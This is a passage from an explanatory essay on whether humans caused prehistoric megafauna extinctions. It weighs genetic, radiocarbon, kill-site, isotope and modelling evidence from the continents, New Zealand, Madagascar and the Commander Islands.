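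DNA from living animals avoids the gaps in the fossil record. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied the DNA of 139 surviving species whose numbers fell widely in prehistory. They linked the declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than to changes in climate, and found that heavier species declined more. Since all these species survived, the study can show only that people probably reduced the numbers of large animals, not that they exterminated any.

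These studies use different kinds of data, but some of the same people worked on them. Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote the 2014 and 2023 studies and the review article that cites them in support of a human cause. Søren Faurby co-wrote the 2014 and 2020 studies. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from three unconnected groups would be.

### The case for climate in North America

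Sandom and colleagues compared regions, but if hunting caused the declines, the number of animals should also have fallen within a single continent as the number of hunters rose. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) looked for this pattern in North America between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago and did not find it.

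Stewart and colleagues used the number of dated remains as a rough guide to how many animals were alive in a given century. They had radiocarbon dates for 521 animals, and 938 dates from hearths and other traces of people. For temperature they used oxygen in the Greenland ice, which tracks the broad changes in North America. Each radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, often centuries wide. Earlier researchers had added these ranges together, which confuses uncertainty about a date with a real change in numbers. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many possible sequences of events that fitted the dates, analysed each one, and combined the results.

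The researchers found no significant relationship between human and animal numbers, whether they analysed all the animals together or separated them by type and region. They did find a significant relationship with temperature. Colder periods had fewer animals, and this held when they widened the study period to between 20,000 and 10,000 years ago. Most of the final declines came around or after the start of the Younger Dryas, about 12,900 years ago, although horses declined earlier.

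This is evidence against a version of overkill in which a rapidly growing human population hunted the megafauna to extinction. It is weaker evidence against P1, because a small population of hunters could exterminate a slow-breeding animal without growing in number, if they killed slightly more each year than were born. Stewart and colleagues accept that people may have contributed in other ways, by removing a few species on which others depended or by splitting herds into groups too small to last. They also could not rule out that rapid warming before the Younger Dryas caused the extinctions.

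The answer also depends on the method. The dates came from Broughton and Weitzel (2018), *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, which had added up the ranges in the older way. That paper linked three cases of extinction to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, argued that radiocarbon dates cannot reliably track human or megafauna populations in this period. Stewart and colleagues defended their approach in a published reply.

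Stewart and colleagues estimate from a count of dated remains that megafauna increased until about the start of the Younger Dryas, but dung fungus spores suggest that large plant-eaters had already become scarce at several sites by then. If the spores are the better guide, the Younger Dryas cold came too late to have started the decline at those sites.

### Australia's missing dates

Australia should be a good test, because its megafauna disappeared long before the end of the ice age and had never met a hominin before *Homo sapiens*. Many researchers place the extinctions between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, as people spread across the continent. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues, 2016) and *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* (van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues,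 2017) both support a human cause.

Radiocarbon dating becomes unreliable at about 50,000 years, so it works badly for the period around people's arrival in Australia. Researchers have to use other methods, such as measuring how long ago sand grains were last exposed to sunlight. According to *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, about a third of Australia's extinct megafauna species have no dates. Some of the others were last recorded well before people arrived, and some may have survived in certain regions for tens of thousands of years afterwards. Critics of the human explanation think the record is too patchy to show a single wave of extinction. Estimates of when people arrived differ by up to about 20,000 years, which makes it even harder to put events in order.

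A rival explanation is climate change. Australia had been drying out for some 400,000 years, and the drying may have passed a threshold that many species could not survive. The spores in the north-east are evidence against this, because they declined thousands of years after the region's noticeable dry episodes and before the vegetation changed. This is good evidence about one area, but one such record is not enough for a continent with many habitats.

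### Why Africa lost less

People have lived in Africa longer than anywhere else, but its large animals fared best, which seems to count against the view that people caused the extinctions. Supporters of that view reply that African animals may have adapted gradually as hominins became better hunters, whereas animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. The most vulnerable African species may also have died out earlier, and diseases that evolved alongside humans may have kept the human population there low.

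Each of these is plausible, but researchers proposed them to explain a pattern they already knew about. Svenning and colleagues admit that it is unclear how the animals would have adapted. The African evidence therefore supports the human explanation less strongly than a successful prediction would, though the contrast with South America is still hard to explain by climate.

The second reason is that vulnerable species had already gone, but researchers disagree about what killed them. Svenning and colleagues see some evidence that hominins before *Homo sapiens* were driving large animals to extinction. ASU News' *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018) describes research that instead attributes the long decline of African megaherbivores to falling carbon dioxide. The fall helped grasses replace trees and shrubs over the last five million years,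 and many of the extinct giants ate leaves. The researchers suggest that only our species may have had widespread effects on large mammals.

A larger study in 2026 also found that the decline was mainly natural, but with a different cause. Juan López Cantalapiedra and colleagues used 3,327 fossil records of 396 species to reconstruct 23 million years of history for Africa's hoofed mammals and their relatives. MNCN's *La escasa aparición de nuevas especies determinó el declive de los megaherbívoros* (2026), a press release from Spain's natural science museum, reports that megaherbivores dwindled because they rarely produced new species, not because they died out faster than smaller species. In the driest periods, animals under 45 kg went extinct about 15% faster than those over a tonne, but produced new species 2.2 times as fast. The researchers think people may have contributed to some recent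 losses but did not cause the overall decline.

This weakens any claim that people caused all of Africa's megafauna losses, but it does little to explain the losses on other continents. A shortage of new species can shrink a group only over millions of years, so it cannot account for dozens of existing species dying out within a few thousand. If anything, the finding makes the more recent losses look more unusual, because the largest animals were by far the most likely to disappear in the late Quaternary extinctions, whereas great size did not make African animals more likely to go extinct as their continent dried.

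People may still have depleted Africa's large animals gradually. Barkai (2026), in *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline*, analysed 71 collections of animal bones that people left at sites in South Africa and Lesotho over a quarter of a million years. Megaherbivores supplied about half the prey by weight in the older collections and 8% in the latest ones. Hunters may have used up the largest animals, but Barkai leaves the cause open. Most of the older sites are on the coast and most of the later ones inland, so the available prey may also have differed.

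### Simulating a world without hunters

P1 depends on what would have happened without people, which researchers can try to estimate with a computer model. The conference abstract *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation* (Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia, 2025) describes a global model of 2,178 mammal species, including humans. Its equations track how each species grows, spreads, competes, and eats or is eaten. The model estimates traits such as breeding rates from body weight, and uses habitat and plant growth to calculate how many plant-eaters a place can feed. A separate simulation provides the past climate.

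The researchers ran the model with and without people. Megafauna went extinct only in the runs with human hunting, although the climate changed in the other runs too. They also held the climate fixed at different points, to separate its effect from that of hunting. They concluded that the warming at the end of the ice age sped up the overkill by making important parts of Eurasia more suitable for people.

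A year later, much of the same team gave the climate a more direct role. In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) reported on a model of about 2,000 species. They wrote that the harsh climate at the height of the ice age created the conditions for the decline, and that the spread of modern humans then made it worse until mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths died out. This second abstract does not report what happened when the team removed hunting from the model.

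The 2025 result matches P1 almost exactly, but a model's results depend on its assumptions. If the equations make animals too tolerant of a changing climate, the simulated animals will survive without people even if real ones would have died out. Neither abstract gives figures for how much each cause contributed or shows how much the results change under different assumptions. The papers add some support to P1, but less than the clear result suggests.

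### What 360 papers conclude

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* reviewed 360 papers and recorded the main cause that each proposed. People were the main cause in 82 papers (23%), climate in another 82, and both in 71 (20%). About a third named no main cause, and a few proposed something else, such as a comet.

Opinion varies with the researcher's field:

| Field | People | Climate | Both |
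|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 36% | 17% | 20% |
| Quaternary science | 15% | 31% | 18% |

In archaeology, 58% of papers name no main cause. Conclusions also vary by region. Papers on Australia and the Americas are split fairly evenly among the three explanations, while those on Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate as the cause. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to people, as do almost all studies of islands.

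The review also gives shares over time, but these are not comparable with the 23% above. They add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out papers that name no main cause. Without those papers, the shares for the whole sample would be 35% for people, 35% for the climate and 30% for both. Support for a human cause has grown only slightly, to around 38% since about 2010. Support for the climate has fallen from a peak of 44% between 2010 and 2014 to 28% in the most recent years, while support for both has risen to 35%.

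An even split between papers doesn't mean that each explanation is equally likely. Counting papers gives a study of one species in Siberia the same weight as a global analysis, and both could be right. Researchers also study some animals and places far more than others. Mammoths get a great deal of attention and ground sloths very little, although most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical climates. A warming climate was most likely to harm cold-adapted animals like mammoths, so a literature with many papers about them will contain many that blame the climate.

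The papers also can't be counted as independent opinions. The reviewers found that a fairly small number of co-author groups shape much of the debate. They link the recent growth in explanations that blame humans to ecologists' global analyses, which many archaeologists distrust because the underlying dates are poor and some datasets contain errors. These criticisms are fair, but the reviewers are not neutral, since they include Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, who made the case for climate in North America.

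The review's categories also do not correspond to P1. A paper that blames both causes supports P1 if it says the animals would have recovered without hunters, and contradicts P1 if it says they would have died out anyway. The count of 71 papers does not separate these views.

### How far P1 holds on the continents

P1 is probably true for the Americas and Australia, although the evidence is much better for the overall pattern than for any particular species. Climate alone could explain the pattern only if each continent had a different climatic cause that struck at about the time people arrived or later, killed mainly large animals, and harmed them more than the many earlier changes they had survived. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable series of coincidences. The best statistical evidence that climate was the cause comes from one continent, and researchers dispute whether the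 data from there can settle the question.

The earlier ice ages are also the main reason to think people were decisive even if the climate had weakened the herds first, because animals that had recovered many times before would probably have recovered again. The argument is weaker for northern Eurasia, where losses did increase with the change in temperature, and for cold-adapted species such as the woolly rhinoceros. In Africa, people may have caused some of the recent losses, but they do not seem to have started the long decline.

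P1 leaves open how people caused the extinctions. Svenning and colleagues think that only hunting, and not habitat change or introduced animals and diseases, explains why the losses fell so heavily on large species everywhere. They infer this from the pattern of extinctions. Direct evidence of hunting is much scarcer, and Australia and New Guinea, which lost nearly all their large animals, have no confirmed kill sites.

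## What kill sites and diets show about hunting

Much of the direct evidence of hunting comes from the Americas, where archaeologists have found stone spear points among the bones of mammoths and other large animals. In July 2026, two teams published conflicting conclusions about this evidence. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues concluded that the first people to spread across the Americas lived mainly by hunting the largest animals they could find. Metin Eren, David Meltzer and colleagues concluded that archaeologists cannot tell how many of the animals people killed and how many they found already dead. If people mostly scavenged mammoths, hunting is a much less likely cause of the mammoths' extinction, and P1 would have to rest on some other human influence.

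### Bones from 50 sites

Potter's team tested whether the first Americans were specialists, who sought out a few kinds of very large animal, or generalists, who ate whatever each place offered, including plants, fish and small game. *Archaeologists tallied bones at 50 Ice Age sites across the Americas* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinion had drifted towards the generalist account over the previous decade. The team included every well-dated site where animal bones clearly lay with artefacts from the earliest widespread cultures. They left out older sites where the signs of human activity are disputed.

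They used three measures. Ubiquity is how often a species appears across the sites. The minimum number of individuals is the fewest animals that could account for the bones, so two left thigh bones mean at least two mammoths, while a left and a right could come from one. Edible biomass is that number multiplied by the estimated weight of meat and fat on each animal. The table gives shares of edible biomass.

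| Region | Sites | Age (years ago) | Main prey | All megaherbivores | Mammals under 44 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska and Yukon | 8 | 14,000–13,300 | Woolly mammoth, 82.6% | about 83% | 0.06% |
| North America (Clovis and related) | 25 | 13,400–12,800 | Columbian mammoth, 73.1% | 87.9% | 0.01% |
| South America (Fishtail and others of the same age) | 17 | 12,900–11,600 | Gomphotheres (extinct relatives of elephants), 52.7%; giant ground sloths, 28.1% | 87.5% | 0.21% |

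News reports are sometimes unclear about what these figures cover. The 83 to 88% range is for megaherbivores, plant-eaters weighing more than a tonne. Megafauna as a whole (here anything over 44 kg, including horses and bison) supplied at least 99.8% in every region. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* presents the 83 to 88% as a share of people's food. But the team measured only plant-eating mammals, so the percentages leave out plants, fish and birds.

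Big animals could make up a high share of the remains because people preferred them or because they were common nearby, so the team estimated how many animals of each kind the surrounding land could support. Hunters who took whatever they came across would leave bones in roughly the same proportions as the living animals. If a valley held 1,000 rabbits for every mammoth, a camp with the remains of five rabbits and five mammoths would suggest a strong preference for mammoths. Potter says that mammoths and ground sloths were rare on the landscape yet dominate the finds, while rabbits and mice "barely register".

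Critics of the specialist account can reply that small animals are undercounted because small bones rot more easily than big ones. To test this, the team multiplied the small-game counts by 100, and megafauna still supplied 98.3% of the edible biomass at the Clovis sites. The adjustment made little difference because an animal with three tonnes of meat and fat counts as much as 3,000 rabbits with a kilogram each. The accuracy of the figures also depends on how much of each mammoth people ate, because the calculation counts all the edible parts of a carcass even if a band took only a few meals from it.

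Archaeologists are also more likely to find and dig sites with mammoth bones. The best answer to this concern comes from four Clovis camps away from any kill site, where megafauna averaged 99.95% of edible biomass. Four camps are a small sample, but Clovis tools are also consistent with a diet of large animals. People from California to Maine carried similar large points and butchering tools, and their sites lack fishing gear and tools for processing plants.

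However, none of the three measures depends on how an animal died, so a mammoth that people found dead adds as much to each as one they speared.

### Hunting and scavenging leave the same traces

Eren's team reviewed the 15 well-documented North American sites where Clovis points lie with the remains of mammoths, mastodons or gomphotheres. Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* explains that such sites are hard to interpret because different processes can produce the same result, a problem archaeologists call equifinality.

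A stone point found among a mammoth's ribs could be the tip of the spear that killed the animal. But people could also have cut meat with such points, so somebody may have lost it while butchering a mammoth that had starved or drowned. Impact damage seen under a microscope is also ambiguous, because hunting, butchering and dropping the tool all produce this kind of wear, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026). A point stuck in a bone would be much better evidence of hunting, but nobody has found a Clovis point, or even a fragment of one, embedded in a bone of these animals.

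Researchers have also argued over whether Clovis points were good enough for hunting large Ice Age mammals. Eren and others questioned this, but Texas State University reported in 2022 that a team led by David Kilby thought the Eren group's findings were probably wrong and that the points were made for such hunting. Even if the points could kill elephants, that doesn't show that anyone used them on a particular elephant.

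A find changes the odds of hunting against scavenging only if it is more likely after one than after the other. If a point among the ribs is equally likely either way, finding one should leave the odds unchanged. An archaeologist must then rely on background knowledge, which Eren's team argues makes some scavenging very likely. Nearly all meat-eating animals scavenge, and so do human groups known from history and anthropology. Meltzer thinks it would be "odd indeed" if Clovis people had been the exception. The team concludes that Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged.

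Eren goes further and concludes that if archaeologists cannot prove killing at any single site, they have no support for overkill either. This doesn't quite follow. If each of the 15 sites had an even chance of being a kill, independently of the others, the chance that none was a kill would be about 1 in 33,000. The sites are not really independent, because a people who never hunted mammoths would have scavenged at every one, but Eren's team doesn't believe that Clovis people never hunted them. We can therefore be unsure about each site and still be nearly certain that some were kills. The sites cannot show how many mammoths Clovis people killed, though, and Eren is right that a claim of *over*killing needs that number.

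Scavenging also doesn't easily explain the pattern that Potter's team found. If mammoths were rare and lived for decades, as elephants do, few would have died in any one year, and people would have had to reach the carcasses while there was still something to eat. Scavenging could easily have supplied some of a people's meat, but it is hard to see how it alone could have supplied most of it.

### What the Anzick child's mother ate

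Both sides cite the bones of a boy, about 18 months old, who was buried about 12,800 years ago near what is now Wilsall, Montana, with more than 100 Clovis tools and other artefacts. Researchers call him Anzick-1, after the family who owned the land where the grave was found in 1968. He is the only Clovis individual whose bones have provided a chemical record of diet.

The record depends on nitrogen, which has a lighter and a heavier stable form. The heavier one, nitrogen-15, builds up along the food chain. A deer has a higher proportion of it than the grass it eats, and a carnivore that eats the deer has a higher proportion still, as the bioanthropologist Melanie Beasley explained in Smithsonian Magazine's *Neanderthals might have eaten maggot infested putrefying meat*. Researchers measure the ratio of heavy to light nitrogen and express its difference from the ratio in air in parts per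 thousand (‰). Each step up the chain adds roughly 3 to 5‰.

Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, used published measurements of the boy to work out what his mother had eaten:

1. His bones had an average nitrogen value of 9.3‰.
2. A nursing baby feeds on its mother's body, which puts it a step above her in the food chain. The team estimated that milk made up two-thirds of his diet, and subtracted 2‰. This gives 7.3‰ for the mother.
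3. A person's bones have a higher value than the food that built them. Subtracting 3.8‰ for this gives 3.5‰ for the mother's diet.
4. The team made similar corrections for carbon, whose value differs between kinds of prey, and compared both results with bones of animals from the region.

Mammoths stood out because they combined high nitrogen values with low carbon values. The values for the mother's diet were close to those of mammoth, elk, bison and camel, and far from those of small mammals. The team then used a statistical model to estimate which mixtures of prey could have given her diet these values.

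In the version of the model with nine kinds of large plant-eater, mammoth supplied an average of 39% of the mother's protein. Adding small mammals lowered mammoth's share to 35%, with small mammals at 4% and all large mammals together at about 96%. A simpler version with four sources gave 35% each for mammoth and elk, 21% for bison and camel together, and 10% for horse. Mammoth was therefore the largest source, or tied for largest, but it supplied less than half of her protein.

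Even these numbers are less certain than they look. The mammoth estimates have margins of 12 to 15 percentage points either way, and the comparison sample included only two mammoths. Nine of the ten food sources in the second version were large animals, which partly guaranteed a high total for large animals. The model also leaves out plants, although Chatters and colleagues argue that a diet with many plants would have given the mother a much lower nitrogen value. In their comparison with other meat-eaters, her values were closest to those of a scimitar-toothed cat, which many researchers think specialised in young mammoths.

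Eren's team argues that nobody could digest as much protein as the mother's nitrogen values seem to imply, and that she may have eaten maggots instead. The idea comes from research on Neanderthals by Beasley and two colleagues, one of whom, John Speth, is also on Eren's team. Beasley's team tested 389 fly larvae from decaying donated human bodies. Some had nitrogen values as high as 43‰, far above those of the flesh they fed on, according to Popular Archaeology's *Neanderthal remains have high nitrogen levels likely because they munched on maggots*.

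How many maggots would it take? Guil-Guerrero (2026), in *Reassessing the Larval Consumption Hypothesis in Neanderthal Diet*, answered this for Neanderthals with a simple formula:

share of protein from maggots = (diet − meat) ÷ (maggots − meat)

Nitrogen values in Neanderthal bones can reach 14‰, which implies a diet of 9‰ if bones are 5‰ higher than food. With meat at 8‰ and maggots at 12‰, the maggot share is (9 − 8) ÷ (12 − 8), or 25%. That was the most favourable case in the range Guil-Guerrero considered realistic, and others required more than 100%, which is impossible.

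This result doesn't carry over directly to Montana, because the Anzick mother's values were much lower. If the rest of her diet averaged, say, 2‰, maggots at 12‰ would have to supply (3.5 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 15%, of her protein to raise the average to 3.5‰. Maggots with higher values could supply less. Maggots could therefore explain her values more easily than those of Neanderthals, but they are also less needed as an explanation, because her values fall among those of local predators, whereas Neanderthals' values exceed those of wolves and hyenas. Her values also don't show that she ate too much protein. Fat contains almost no nitrogen, so somebody who got most of her energy from mammoth fat, and only a modest amount from lean meat, could have the same nitrogen value as somebody who ate mostly lean meat.

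The mammoth explanation therefore seems better, though the evidence comes from a single person. Even if it were certain, it would not settle the dispute, because isotopes can show that a woman ate mammoth but not whether anyone killed it. Maggots would not prove scavenging either, since they also grow in hunted meat that people have kept too long.

### From hunting to extinction

Archaeologists, including some of the same people, were having much the same argument more than twenty years ago. In 2003 Grayson and Meltzer counted 14 sites with secure evidence that people had hunted extinct mammals in North America, 12 with mammoths and two with mastodons. No other extinct genus had a demonstrable kill site, although horse fossils were more common than those of mammoths or mastodons. The same year, Nicole Waguespack and Todd Surovell, who later joined Potter's team, compiled bones from 33 Clovis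 sites in *Clovis Hunting Strategies, or How to Make out on Plentiful Resources*. They argued that Clovis people were specialised hunters who also took some small game.

Paul Martin had replied to the shortage of kill sites by saying that overkill happened too fast to leave many. Grayson and Meltzer objected that a hypothesis that predicts a lack of evidence for itself is closer to faith than to science. Missing kill sites indeed cannot count in favour of overkill, but they count only weakly against it. If hunters killed 1,000 mammoths a year for 500 years, and one carcass in 30,000 was preserved and later found with a spear point beside it, archaeologists would now have about 17 sites. They would have the same number if hunters had killed a tenth as many mammoths and each carcass had been ten times as likely to be preserved and found this way. The list of prey has also grown since 2003.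 Chatters and colleagues cite hunting of horses and camels at Wally's Beach, just before Clovis times, and Potter's South American sites add ground sloths.

Plentiful kill sites would not prove overkill either. Grayson and Meltzer point out that people in France ate reindeer for tens of thousands of years, and the animals disappeared from there only when the ice age ended. The Anzick mother may have eaten as much elk as mammoth, yet elk are still common, while horses, which she seems to have eaten rarely, died out across the continent. Chatters and colleagues suspect that horses were already scarce by then, which would explain their small share of her diet but not what had made them scarce.

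Potter's case for a human role therefore depends on timing as well as diet. In Alaska, mammoths and horses were gone by about 13,300 years ago. The Clovis-era megafauna were gone by 12,800, and the gomphotheres and giant sloths of South America by 11,600. Each time, people arrived and overlapped with the animals for a while before the animals died out. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case for hunting as a major factor, with climate change making the animals more vulnerable. The sequence was probably less tidy, since Svenning and colleagues think some American species survived thousands of years longer.

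The bones are more informative about P2. Whether people speared mammoths or found them dead, they butchered and ate them. Some critics of the specialist account suggest that hunters killed mammoths only occasionally, to win prestige. That is an ordinary human motive too, and it doesn't require wanting mammoths gone.

P1 depends on how many animals people killed each year compared with how many were born. Heaps of bones and nitrogen isotope values don't measure that ratio.

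## Islands and recorded extinctions

The evidence of when people arrived is better for islands settled late than for the continents, and in one case so is the evidence of how many animals they killed. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that bird extinctions peaked in about 1300 CE, at roughly 80 times the natural rate, as people first reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. Among large animals, New Zealand's moa are the clearest case.

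### New Zealand's moa

Moa were wingless birds related to ostriches and emus. The nine species weighed from about 12 kg to 250 kg. They lived long, had few young, and had never met a predator as efficient as a human.

People probably arrived in New Zealand in the mid-13th century, according to a model based on more than 1,500 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, described in Scimex's *New dates for Māori settlement of Aotearoa (New Zealand)*. The model also found that people settled the North and South Islands at measurably different times. On the South Island, eggshells from early settlements suggest that moa hunting began after a volcanic eruption in about 1314, according to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014). *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa* (Perry, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) used bones from places where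 nobody had lived to estimate how long the birds lasted. It concluded that moa had gone from the South Island lowlands by 1400 and had probably died out completely by 1425. That is about 110 years after hunting began on the South Island and 175 years after people first settled in New Zealand.

Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that New Zealand still had very few people when the last moa died. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* gives their upper limit as 2,000 people, and VOA gives it as 2,500. New Zealand is slightly larger than the United Kingdom, so even the higher figure leaves more than 100 square kilometres per person. The moa's extinction shows that a small population of hunters can exterminate a slow-breeding animal.

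P1 would still be in doubt if moa had already been dying out when people arrived. An earlier study had used a limited amount of DNA to argue that eruptions or disease caused moa numbers to collapse before then. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, using DNA from 281 birds of four species. All the birds came from five sites within 10 km of each other on the South Island, and most had lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction.

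When a population stays small for a long time, only a few parents pass on their genes. Chance then removes some genetic variants and makes others more or less common. Allentoft and colleagues found neither change in any of the four moa species. Even when they compared only the ten oldest and ten youngest birds of a species, the two groups were genetically alike. They also simulated different histories for the largest of the four, the South Island giant moa. A growing population fitted the DNA about five times as well as a shrinking one. They estimate that about 25,000 of these birds were alive when people landed, while a separate ecological model gives about 14,000.

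The simulations are less precise than this suggests. When the team let the population either grow or shrink, the plausible range ran from a fourfold increase to a 26-fold decline. The stable variants are better evidence, but they are also limited. The extinction was so fast that it left no mark on the DNA, so a sudden crash a few decades before people arrived might not have left one either. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if moa had been stable for thousands of years and then collapsed just before people arrived.

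Climate is a poor alternative explanation for the moa's extinction. *New Zealand was first settled in the 13th century study finds* (2022) reports that the South Island's human population levelled off around 1340 and fell between 1380 and 1420, as moa disappeared and a cool period called the Little Ice Age began. Moa had already survived a full ice age, and the lowland birds were nearly gone before this cooling began.

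Hunting was one of several human pressures. In Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction*, Janet Wilmshurst, one of Perry's co-authors, mentions over-hunting, changes to the landscape and introduced predators. Settlers burned large areas of forest and brought rats and dogs. Hunting was probably the main cause, given how many moa remains early settlements contain, but nobody has measured how much each pressure contributed. P1 doesn't depend on the relative contributions, because people caused all of these pressures.

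P2 is also easier to support here than for mammoths. Large, tame birds fed the first settlers well. After the birds were gone, food was scarce for centuries, and *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of easy prey to more warfare and the building of fortified villages. Nobody would have chosen these results. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* studies Māori ancestral sayings that preserve the memory of the lost animals, so later generations, at least, were not indifferent to the animals.

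### Farmers, herders and foragers on Madagascar

Madagascar lost its giant lemurs, hippopotamuses and elephant birds, and many researchers thought these extinctions had followed the same course as New Zealand's. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, still describes overexploitation as the leading cause in both places. Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, reject that account because the dates don't fit it.

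Stone tools in a rock shelter in the far north suggest that people were on Madagascar more than 4,000 years ago, and someone butchered a hippo in the south-west about 3,500 years ago. Yet the populations of large animals did not collapse until about 1,000 years ago. By then, farming and herding villages had begun to spread from the north, where they had appeared about 1,300 years ago as trade across the Indian Ocean grew.

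Godfrey and colleagues compared four explanations, each of which predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | Expected order of events | Wetter regions | Driest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Collapse soon after the first hunters arrive | Not supported | Not supported |
| Drought | Collapse during a severe drought | Fails for the main collapse | Fits the early declines |
| Drought, then hunting | Hunters reduce weakened herds, fires follow, and livestock arrive later | Little support | Fits two sites, but drought alone fits them better |
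| Change of livelihood | Collapse as farming and herding spread | Strong support | Fits the final extinctions |

The best evidence for the last explanation comes from stalagmites in Anjohibe, a cave in the north-west. The oxygen in each layer of a stalagmite reflects rainfall, and the carbon reflects the plants growing above the cave. Between about 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, grasses replaced much of the woodland. Rainfall hardly changed over that period, which rules out drought as the cause, but people clearing and burning land for crops and cattle could explain the change.

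In the dry south-west, a severe drought began about 1,600 years ago, and trees and large animals declined before any farmers came. The same species had lived through similar droughts before, so Godfrey and colleagues doubt that this one would have wiped them out. They think herders did, partly because people, cattle and hunting dogs gathered at the few remaining sources of water.

Hunting seems to have increased once people no longer needed it. Heaps of butchered bones appear near water from about 1,200 years ago. One reason is that farming supported more people. Godfrey and colleagues suggest another: foragers who lived on wild animals had a reason not to use them up, whereas for herders wild meat was only an extra. This is more speculative, since the early foragers may have done little damage because there were few of them.

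The argument depends on people having arrived early, which some archaeologists dispute. In *New evidence of megafaunal bone damage indicates late colonization of Madagascar*, Anderson, Clark and colleagues (2018) found almost no cut marks on the bones of extinct animals from several south-western sites. They think people came much later, and that hunting there was at most "imperceptible overkill", light but steady hunting that killed slow-breeding animals faster than they could reproduce. If they are right, people and giant lemurs did not coexist for thousands of years, and Madagascar again looks more like New Zealand. Godfrey and colleagues reply that a careful recent excavation uncovered hippo bones with the same kind of chop marks that critics had dismissed as damage from digging.

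P1 holds on either view, because both sides think the animals would probably have lasted without people, or at least without farmers. P3 is weaker if Godfrey and colleagues are right, because a person with a spear could kill a giant lemur 4,000 years ago as surely as 1,000 years ago. The number of people changed, as did how they used the land and perhaps how much they depended on the animals.

### Steller's sea cow

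Written records exist for one extinct giant. In 1741 a Russian expedition led by Vitus Bering was shipwrecked on the Commander Islands, between Kamchatka and the Aleutians. The naturalist Georg Steller found a relative of the dugong there that weighed around five tonnes, ate kelp and could barely submerge. Fur traders followed, and the last report of a living animal dates from 1768.

Turvey and Risley (2005), in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, calculated that crews had killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate. According to Black (2010), in *Sea Otters, Hunters, and Steller's Sea Cows*, a herd of 1,500 could have sustained the loss of about 17 animals a year, but crews killed about 123 and left many of them to rot. One sea cow reportedly fed 33 men for a month (Davis, *Steller's sea cow*). At that rate, 17 animals would have fed fewer than 50 men for a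 year, even with no waste.

These numbers come from a 19th-century naturalist, Leonhard Stejneger, who called the records "very defective". They are also somewhat inconsistent, since 123 kills a year would have wiped out 1,500 sea cows by 1756, which is too early. Turvey and Risley therefore concluded that there had probably been about 2,900. If the sustainable catch rises in proportion to the herd, a herd of that size could have withstood the loss of roughly 33 a year. The crews would then have killed about four times the sustainable number instead of seven times, which is still far more than enough to exterminate the species.

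Hunting may not have been the only way people killed sea cows. The traders had come for sea otters, which eat sea urchins, which eat kelp. Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016), in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller’s sea cow*, argue that the loss of the otters would have starved the sea cows even if nobody had touched them:

1. Hunters took 8,226 otters from the islands, all but 25 of them by 1753, so the otters were nearly gone by then.
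2. When otters crashed in the nearby Aleutians in the 1990s, urchins multiplied and the density of kelp fell tenfold within about eight years. By analogy, the Commander Islands lost their kelp around 1750.
3. Dugongs in Australia stopped breeding and died in large numbers after losing their seagrass. The researchers applied those death rates to 1,500 sea cows from 1750 onwards. On average, one was left by 1768, and never more than six.

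Starting with 2,900 animals would only about double the number of survivors, so the result doesn't depend much on the size of the herd. It depends more on the second step, which is uncertain because nobody recorded what happened to the kelp. Turvey and Risley thought the otters' decline probably didn't matter. Estes and colleagues accept that hunting may have killed most of the sea cows, so the disagreement is mainly over whether the species would have died out without it.

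Either cause would support P1, but the harms differ in kind. The crews speared sea cows deliberately, for food. If the kelp vanished, the traders also starved them as a side effect of selling otter fur, through a chain of events that no sailor in 1750 could have known about. Neither harm involved malice, and Turvey and Risley think the hunters assumed the supply was endless.

Sharko, Boulygina and colleagues (2021), in *Steller’s sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct*, concluded that the final population may have been on the verge of extinction before Bering arrived. They inferred from one animal's DNA that its ancestors' numbers had fallen to a low point about 400,000 years ago, and found that it had about as little genetic variety as some of the last mammoths. Campos, Bullen and colleagues (2022), in *Steller’s sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological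 context*, answered that the animal came from islands that deep water had always cut off from the rest of the species' range, so its DNA may show only when a few sea cows became stranded there. A population that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years after its low point was also very unlikely to die out on its own within 27 years of Bering's arrival.

Steller's sea cow had once lived along coasts from Japan to Mexico. By 1741 it was abundant only in the one place without people, which Estes and colleagues take as evidence that people had wiped it out elsewhere. But archaeologists have found few sea cow bones in ancient settlements, so it is unclear how people did this.

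### What drives extinctions now

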